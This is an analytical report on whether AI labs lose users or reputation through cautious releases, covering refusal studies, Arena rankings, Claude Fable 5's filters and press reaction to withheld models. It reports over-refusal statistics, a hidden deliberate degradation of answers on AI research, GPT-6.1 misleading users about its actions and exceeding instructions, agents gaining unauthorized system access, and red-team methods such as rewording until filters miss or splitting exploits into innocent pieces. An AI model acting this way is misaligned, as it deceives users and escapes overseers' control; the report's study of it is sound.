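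### Whether refused users leave

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used real chat logs from 15 models to study whether people stop using a product, which ratings and votes don't show. People who send risky requests may be quicker to leave whatever answer they get, so Kireyev made use of the fact that a chatbot's choice of words is partly random. This means it sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. For example, two conversations with Vicuna-13b opened with the same request for a violent gangster's speech. In one, the model refused and the user left; in the other, it complied and the user carried on.

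The study measured whether people sent another message after the first reply. Some models appeared in more than one set of logs, and the study had enough data for a precise estimate for 13 combinations of a model and a set of logs. In seven of them, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

The loss was largest for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, at 17.4 points, compared with 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. The loss also depended on the users. When GPT-4o refused a request, the loss was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a sample that Kireyev had weighted towards risky requests. After refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of users' written follow-ups repeated or escalated the request.

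A lab that looked only at raw logs could badly overestimate how many users a cautious release drives away. For one model, Koala-13b, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the difference shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests. A manager who saw only the first number might loosen a filter to win back users who would have left anyway.

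These figures are not cancellation rates, since someone who stops after one refusal may return the next morning. The logs came from research sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products. Some of the people who gave up had asked for something dangerous, and the safeguard was meant to turn them away.

Strict models lose users partly because their rivals are less strict. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, built a model of user choice from Arena votes. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests. If every model followed the same refusal policy, the proprietary ones could gain market share. These are estimates based on votes by people who were not paying for the models.

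### From votes to rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns its votes into a public ranking. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which scores each AI model so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Unless the ranking makes an exception for refusals, losing a vote by refusing lowers the score as much as losing by giving a bad answer.

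Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal makes a win about 37 percentage points less likely and a loss 32 points more likely. Suppose two models are equally good, a tie counts as half a win, and one model refuses 3 in every 100 requests that the other answers. Its Arena score would be roughly 7 points lower, or 24 points lower if it refused 10 in 100. Arena described a gain of about 11 points as minimal when critics said that testing many versions before release inflated scores. A few extra refusals should therefore matter only when scores are close, but a very strict filter could drop a model several places.

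Labs quote these rankings when they launch a model, and buyers consult them. A refusal that annoyed a few voters can therefore affect which model a company buys, even if the company has never used the model that refused and would never send it a risky request. The rankings also give labs a reason to loosen a model's filters before release, while it is collecting its first votes.

It is unclear whether current rankings correct for refusals. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that chooses which models to compare so that popular ones don't dominate, but this doesn't address refusals. Tang et al. (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question the usual assumption that a tie means two models are equally strong. They found that ties were more common on very easy and highly objective questions, and they recommend that ratings account for the type of question.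 This matters for refusals because 41% of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data ended in a tie, and a tie between two models that both refused is almost no evidence of which is better.

Excluding every vote that involves a refusal would remove the penalty for refusing, but a model could then avoid losing points by declining any question it would answer badly. It might be fairer to exclude only votes on requests that independent reviewers consider dangerous, and to publish each model's refusal rate on the rest.

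### The backlash to GPT-5

Users can quickly get a lab to reverse a decision when many of them complain. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and moved everyone on ChatGPT to it, including people who preferred older models such as GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose work routines had broken and others who missed GPT-4o as they would a friend. One angry Reddit post got 10,000 upvotes. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return.

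People objected mainly to losing a familiar product without warning, not to a cautious launch. But OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, and some of the warmth people missed may have been flattery. When a lab bundles a safety improvement with an unpopular change, complaints about the change can lead it to reverse the improvement.

That autumn, ChatGPT began passing some sensitive or emotional conversations to a stricter model, even when a subscriber had chosen GPT-4o. Subscribers complained that they were paying for one model and getting another. Customers of Claude Fable 5 also objected to its safeguards in 2026. The complaints show that falling back to a stricter model can irritate paying users, but not how many left.

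### Claude's rise after the Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In the following days, the company's app reached the top of Apple's download chart, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026), which credits Axios.

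People who downloaded Claude that week gave up nothing for Anthropic's principles. The app had the same filters as before and no delay, and the customer that lost out was the Pentagon. A cautious launch, by contrast, makes users themselves wait longer or get more refusals. The dispute was also easy to follow and widely covered, whereas few people hear about an extra month of testing.

The chart is also a crude measure, because it reflects new downloads over a short period. Publicity alone could have caused the rise, whatever people thought of Anthropic's position. The episode does support part of Amodei's "race to the top", because it suggests that a reputation for principle can attract customers. But it is poor evidence that customers reward careful releases, since downloads rose even though Anthropic had weakened its promise to hold back dangerous models at about the same time.

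## The launch of Claude Fable 5 and the loosening of its filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with filters that it knew would block harmless requests from its own paying users. Nolan (2026) noted that day, in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company had at first considered models of this class too dangerous for general release. Users complained about the filters at once, and by September Anthropic had loosened them twice.

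| Date in 2026 | What changed | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with strict filters | Many |
| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make hidden limits on AI research visible | More |
| 12 June | Government order takes the model offline | – |
| 1 July | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | More |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | Fewer |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with looser cybersecurity rules | Fewer |

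### Strict on purpose

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. Fable differs in its safeguard classifiers, which at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

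In its launch post, Anthropic conceded that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between customers. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would trigger a filter constantly, while someone drafting contracts might never trigger one.

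Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It blocked a wider set this time because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

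A broad filter was also quick to build. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Using the broad filter spared most customers that wait but restricted those whose work looked dangerous.

Some of the false positives involved plainly harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being downgraded to the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer a day later. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as quoted in Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

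### Hidden limits on AI research

The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that affected far fewer requests. When people asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which reports safety tests and safeguards, but not in the launch post, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

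Much of the anger was about the secrecy. A researcher who gets a poor answer from such a model cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or was restricted from using it, which undermines any test of the model. Goldman reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would worsen the imbalance of power.

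Anthropic backed down the evening after the launch, apologising for "the wrong tradeoff" and promising that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped the restriction.

With its apology, Anthropic warned that people can get round visible limits more easily, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. The Hacker News user frb reposted the warning in full in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. An attacker who sees a fallback notice knows the attempt has failed, and can reword the request until no notice appears and the answer is known to be genuine. If the limit is hidden, every attempt gets an answer, and the attacker has to work out which answers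 to trust.

Suppose each rewording of a banned request has an independent 2% chance of slipping past the filter. Someone who can see every block and tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. To cut that chance to 2%, the filter would have to miss only about one attempt in 2,500. Unless the classifier itself improves, that means flagging more requests that merely resemble the banned ones, and many of those will be harmless. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so their chance of success is probably higher.

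After the outcry, Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it, and expected to annoy more people as a result. Critics had mostly objected to the concealment, so their reaction gives labs a reason to announce their limits but much less reason to loosen them.

### Benchmark scores with and without the filters

The filters also made it hard for outsiders to measure the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from several testing organisations, which had to decide how to score questions that Fable 5 declined to answer.

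Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, gave Fable 75.14% on its overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had supplied about two in every five of the correct answers credited to Fable on that test.

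The filters had a smaller effect on Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable outcomes. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the same tasks. With the diverted tasks included, Fable's pass rate fell to 22.0% and GPT-5.5's rose to 24.0%. The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder for GPT-5.5, so the filters probably account for most of Fable's drop.

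Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first on its Intelligence Index, even though the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks. The ranking counted Opus 4.8's answers on those tasks. Buyers who looked only at overall rankings would hardly have noticed the filters, but those who looked at science scores might have ruled Fable out.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable because Anthropic's data retention rule meant the company would have stored the private test questions for 30 days.

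### The withdrawal and the return

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government imposed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

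Fable came back with stricter filters. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Pressure from officials had therefore tightened the filters, the opposite of what customers were pushing for, and some of the later loosening may only have reversed the July tightening.

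The episode also makes the usage figures for June hard to interpret. Customers could not use the model for most of the month, and some may have stayed away because they feared another shutdown. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might move to AI from their own countries. After 7 July, subscribers on most plans also had to buy usage credits to use Fable, so a fall in use after that date could simply reflect the price.

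### Why the filters stepped in less often

Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that it believes are probably harmless, in case a dangerous one looks safer than it is. It calls this band of requests the "safety margin", but "buffer" is a clearer name because the band is only one part of a lab's wider safety margin. Anthropic made the buffer much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

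Filters can intervene less often because the classifier gets better at telling prohibited requests from allowed ones, because the lab loosens the threshold and so shrinks the safety buffer, or because the lab bans fewer uses. Anthropic's documents partly show which of these reasons apply to the two updates.

| | Biology, August | Cybersecurity, September |
|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | Yes, retrained on rewritten rules | Probably |
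| Smaller buffer | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Fewer banned uses | No, according to Anthropic | Yes, for flaws in source code |
| Change in dangerous requests missed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for real traffic |

### The biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, describing harmless uses in detail, then consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

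If the new classifier still catches every request that the rules forbid, at least 85% of the biology requests that the old one blocked were within the rules. But Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. The company checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, which could mean 99.9% of the time or 95%.

The number of dangerous requests that the filter misses almost certainly rose, at least slightly. The launch filter blocked nearly all biology, so it only had to recognise the subject. Its replacement has to distinguish dangerous biology from harmless biology, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated groups disguise dangerous work as harmless. Even a very good classifier will sometimes fail at this harder task. The increase in misses may be tiny and well worth the benefit to doctors and students, but Anthropic has not published a side-by-side test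 of the two filters that would show how large it is.

A count of fallbacks also doesn't show which model answers the flagged requests. Opus 4.8 answered them in June, and the newer Opus 5 did by August. The change made fallbacks less annoying for harmless users, but it also gave anyone with bad intentions a better model. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable.

### The cybersecurity update

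Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed a drop in biology interventions among the improvements. This was probably the August reduction, announced again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model says it has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The roughly 60% cut in cybersecurity interventions was new. Anthropic describes it as an average per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool, in wording that Kelly quotes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Kelly also calls this 60% fewer false positives, but the figure covers all interventions, including justified ones.

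The reduction is relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards, which Anthropic had tightened in July. For example, if interventions ran at 100 a day at launch in June and the July classifier raised them to 150, a 60% cut would bring them down to 60, only 40% below the launch level. The system card confirms that false positives are lower than at launch, but its text does not say by how much.

Part of the reduction came from a shorter list of banned uses. In July, Anthropic had published a detailed list of what the filters should stop. The company wanted to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, and to allow many simpler searches. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It still blocks searches in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be working, and it still refuses to write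 exploits. In June, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities.

Anthropic reasons that people with access to source code are mostly defenders, but that is less true of open-source software, which attackers can also read. A stronger argument is that the new permission adds little to what the public already had. In Anthropic's tests on open-source programs, the unfiltered model found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which already allowed such searches. The unfiltered model's advantage was in exploiting flaws. It took complete control of a program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. But the test counts any memory crash as a find, so it might not reveal an advantage in spotting the subtle flaws that the July rules were meant to cover.

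The classifier also appears to have improved. It blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's had, yet the two models were about equally hard for an automated attacker to break. That attacker gets up to 400 calls, can tell when it is blocked and can go back and try another route, so the test covers the problem with visible limits. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker extracted useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

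Fable 5.1 also got the top score on Anthropic's main test of how many harmful cybersecurity requests the filters catch. A perfect score doesn't rule out a small decline, since catching all of 500 examples, for instance, would be consistent with missing up to about 0.6% of similar requests. The test covers only what the policy counts as harmful, so Anthropic can permit a new activity without lowering the score.

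People can also build something harmful out of permitted requests. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions they got one by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. A longer list of permitted uses gives attackers more pieces, though Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results on their own.

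The model's own refusals, which are separate from the classifiers, are easier to judge because Anthropic published error rates for both harmless and harmful requests. In the Claude app, Fable 5 refused 0.59% of harmless but sensitive requests, and Fable 5.1 refused 0.34%. Both versions handled about 99.5% of harmful requests safely, so the drop in wrongful refusals came with no measurable loss of safety. Without the app's standing instructions, as when developers use the model directly, the share of harmful requests handled safely fell from 96.9% to 94.7%, while wrongful refusals were already close to zero.

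### Whether customers left

No public figures show how many customers Anthropic lost because of the filters, but two accounts suggest that its caution lost it some business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the 30-day storage rule.

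Spending data don't show businesses leaving Anthropic in large numbers in July, when Fable returned with its stricter coding filter. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* tracks what American businesses pay for AI, based on billing data from about 70,000 companies that use Ramp's payment cards. That month, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic, up 1.1 percentage points from June. OpenAI gained only 0.23 points, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*.

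Fable sold less well than expected. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of July spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%, with Fable behind both, according to a Ramp breakdown that Willison reproduced. Willison thought the breakdown supported the idea that Fable's price had made it less popular, and PYMNTS also blamed the price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that relatively cheap models were driving the growth in use across the market, which fits that explanation. This evidence doesn't rule out that the filters also contributed.

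A business that tired of Fable's fallbacks could move to Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July with filters that triggered less often. Ramp would still count that business as an Anthropic customer even if it spent less, so counting customers would miss this likely form of the penalty.

Anthropic could measure the penalty from its own records. The August update mainly affected people with biology and health questions, so the company could check whether use of Fable rose more among health-care customers than among, say, law firms after 7 August. If it did, that would suggest the old filter had been driving work away. The September release is much less useful for this, because Anthropic improved the model, cut some prices and loosened the filters on the same day.

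It is also unclear how far complaints caused the loosening. Anthropic had promised on launch day to reduce false positives, so it would probably have narrowed the filters without any complaints. But Axios linked the September changes to customers' concerns about refusals, and the changes came in a month when many people expected the company to file for its share sale. Complaints and commercial pressure may have sped up a change that Anthropic already intended to make.

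Allowing searches of source code is harder to explain as correcting a mistake, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked some of those searches in its July rules. But it had also said at the time that the classifiers might change in response to feedback, and it had already allowed the same searches on Opus 5.

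## Press and expert reaction to withheld and delayed models

People could complain about Claude Fable 5's filters because they were using the model. When a lab withholds a model, outsiders can't try it, so most form an opinion from news stories and the experts quoted in them. If the coverage makes a careful lab look slow or timid, its reputation could suffer before it loses any customers.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic content analysis of the tone of this coverage. Individual articles and named commentators show which reactions occurred, but not how common each one was. From OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to its GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, the critics on record doubted a lab's motives or took the delay as a sign that its product was dangerous, but seldom mocked it for falling behind.

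### What the labs held back

| Case | What the lab held back | Stated reason | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | The full-size model | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Almost nine months | Full release in November 2019 |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Public access | Skill at finding software vulnerabilities | About two months | A filtered version, Fable 5, in June |
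| Astra, August 2026 | Some training, and the launch | Possibly "critical" hacking ability | About a month | Launch in early September, with limits |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | Need for more safeguards | About a month | Training resumed by 23 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A launch planned for October | Dishonesty and exceeding its instructions | For good | A successor, GPT-6.2, by early December |

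GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fluent text, which was new in 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so at first it published only a small version. It then released larger versions in steps, which it called staged release. When it published the full model that November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

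Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos in 2026, then released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) calls Fable 5 a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, at which a model can break into well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI said this was why it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model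 learns from rewards (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had no public launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much the hold delayed its release.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, and on 28 September it said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on schedule. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The *Wall Street Journal*'s *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.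 OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

All of OpenAI's holds in 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents at several labs had gained access to outside computer systems without permission.

OpenAI had also limited an earlier model, GPT-5.6, but at the government's request. A White House official told Axios that with Astra, the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay. Critics can hardly dismiss a limit as the lab's publicity stunt when officials asked for it. Any business lost over such a limit is also poor evidence of a launch penalty, as with the June shutdown of Fable 5.

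### Praise with conditions

Several academics praised OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published their statements the next day in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would hold back a model because of poor safety results. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

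Most of the praise came with a demand for outside control. Barez wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed OpenAI's attention to safety but wanted enforceable rules, adding that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

Jasper Jackson of the newsletter Transformer took a similar position in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). Jackson gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for the decision but found it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was the one making it. Jackson also criticised OpenAI for failing to secure its models internally and for being slow to tell Australian officials about one of the incidents.

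The August slowdown had supporters too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, saw it as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Several senior safety and ethics staff had already left OpenAI, and he thought more researchers would have left without a pause. Amodei says Anthropic's responsible practices help it recruit, and Freedman's comment suggests that caution can also help a lab keep its staff.

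OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 had defenders. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI warned that such technology could fill the web with plausible prose and drown out all other speech. Seven years later he criticized Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, which shows that someone can take a danger seriously and still object to how a lab restricts access.

### Mockery and disbelief

The jokes on record in the press are mostly about hypocrisy, rather than about a lab that can't keep up, which would be the most obvious form of a launch penalty. On 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay, Sam Altman published a warning about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, adding, "If only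 there was someone who could do something about it." The same article described Anthropic's delay matter-of-factly. Landymore may have mocked only Altman because Altman had issued a warning, while Amodei had announced a costly decision.

Some coverage of OpenAI's August slowdown was unflattering. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said the company was slowing down "for once", a dig at its earlier haste. The word "blinks" in the Axios headline made the pause sound like a loss of nerve. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to pause, so readers could conclude either that OpenAI was more careful than Anthropic or that its models were in worse shape.

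A more serious criticism was that the danger of GPT-2 was exaggerated. The *Guardian* ran a headline that the model might be "too dangerous to release", a stronger claim than OpenAI made in its own announcement. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Anima Anandkumar, then at the California Institute of Technology and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its work.

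Similar suspicions surfaced in September 2026, when Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with rival labs. Siddiqui's (2026) report was headlined *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, which cast the company as an opportunist, although the article described resignations and security breaches that gave it reason to worry. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) offered a financial explanation for the whole industry's talk of slowing down. Spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not appeal to investors, so a slower pace could suit labs that are courting them.

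Investors disagree about whether such warnings are sincere. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to curb his talk of doom. Another Anthropic investor found the company's warnings credible and doubted that anyone else in the industry would be as candid.

A lab would do better to answer this kind of scepticism by letting outsiders examine the risk, since launching sooner wouldn't answer it. The scepticism therefore gives labs less reason to cut safety work than ridicule for slowness would.

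### Caution as a warning sign

News of a precaution can also frighten people. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) covered the August pause under a headline about "dark signs" emerging. Model-routing entrepreneur Joseph Perla told Axios "this is sci-fi stuff" when describing researchers' worries. Readers who had never heard of Astra learned about it as something its makers feared.

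Some people responded to the alarm by demanding much more caution. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" and called on governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems. Jackson pointed out that the version of Astra already on sale also carried some risk.

Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the decision to postpone GPT-6.1 followed weeks of "fierce criticism" of OpenAI over the incidents. The press was criticizing the company mainly for carelessness. A launch of GPT-6.1 that ended in another incident would probably have brought far worse coverage than the hold did, so bad publicity gave OpenAI a reason to be more careful.

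This may not hold in a year with fewer incidents. The incidents had made journalists more ready to take safety failures seriously. In 2019, by contrast, hardly anyone had seen a language model do harm, and many researchers found OpenAI's caution strange.

### What the labs gave up

A lab that withholds a model for publicity should prefer to do so when it has little to lose. OpenAI had little to lose with GPT-2 because it had no paying customers for the model, so the decision barely counts as a cautious launch. OpenAI lost the goodwill of some researchers but became much better known. A month after the announcement it set up a for-profit arm, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. None of this shows that publicity was the motive, but the decision to withhold the model is only weak evidence against it.

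Anthropic gave up about two months of public sales of Mythos, and nobody outside the company knows how much those sales were worth. OpenAI lost launch time with Astra too, and it wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also conceded that reserving Astra's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

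GPT-6.1 is the hardest case to explain as marketing, partly because the stated reason for holding it back was that it misleads users about what it has done. Unlike a warning that a model is too good at hacking, this doesn't advertise the model's abilities, and it might make customers wonder about the models they already use. OpenAI also made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. Jackson thought the timing would hurt.

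The announcement was also partly an advertisement. Zeff reported that GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, and that OpenAI expected its successors to be more capable still. According to Jackson, the company planned to build later versions on the same base model, the product of pretraining. It therefore kept part of its investment, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s word "scrapping" overstates what it discarded.

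Critics also suspect labs of slowing down to win favourable regulation. The GPT-6.1 announcement came the day before a White House meeting with AI executives, so a display of responsibility was well timed. OpenAI later proposed shared safety standards, and Amodei has asked Congress to regulate the industry. But a lab that truly feared losing ground through caution would also ask for rules that bind its rivals, so these requests are consistent with either motive. The content of the rules would be better evidence, and Barez warned that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit.

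### Whether outsiders could check

In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published a similar-sized copy of GPT-2, made with roughly $50,000 of free cloud computing. OpenAI published its own full model less than three months later. The lack of evidence of misuse suggests that the fears about GPT-2 were exaggerated, but misuse of a text generator is hard to detect, and the delay may have given people time to prepare.

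The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Axios reported that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The findings are some independent evidence against the claim that Anthropic invented the danger, though they don't establish that it was right to withhold Mythos in April.

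The institute's findings on Astra were less favourable than OpenAI's own. In August, OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. On 1 September it called Astra its "most aligned model to date", based mostly on its own tests. One test gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, when Astra was already on sale, the institute published simulations in which the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, Jackson reported.

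The two results come from different tests, so Astra could have improved on one and got worse on the other. The institute also noted that Astra often seemed aware it was in a simulation. Still, an independent tester found more cause for concern than OpenAI's launch announcement had suggested, which is the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to promote Astra.

Of the decisions to withhold a model, OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 looks least like marketing, but it is also the hardest to verify because the model was never released for outsiders to examine. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, one of the areas in which the model fell short. Baronchelli thought that a failure to respect boundaries could be a real public risk, but that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely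 this model was to cause harm.

### Delays and the shortage of computing power

OpenAI was short of computing power that September. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, to protect capacity for existing subscribers using Astra. Pausing training can free chips to run a popular new model, so OpenAI might have had a practical reason to do what it described as a safety measure.

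The dates don't support the explanation that OpenAI's August pause in training was meant to free chips for customers. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, shortly before Astra went on sale and needed capacity of its own. If OpenAI had wanted to free chips, it would have been better off extending the pause.

A capacity shortage is a more plausible explanation for the second pause than for the first, because the second began about two weeks after OpenAI closed Pro to new subscribers. But OpenAI had openly blamed capacity for closing the plan and could have done so again, without telling the press that its unreleased model was dishonest. It could also have launched GPT-6.1 at a high price or to a limited number of customers, as companies short of supply often do. The shortage may have made the pause less expensive without being the reason for it, since a lab that can't serve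 more customers loses less revenue by postponing a model that would attract them.

Safety work also uses computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system, which checks models' actions and reasoning for signs of trouble, needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, running the system would reduce the amount of monitored work by about a sixth. OpenAI's caution may therefore have caused part of the shortage.

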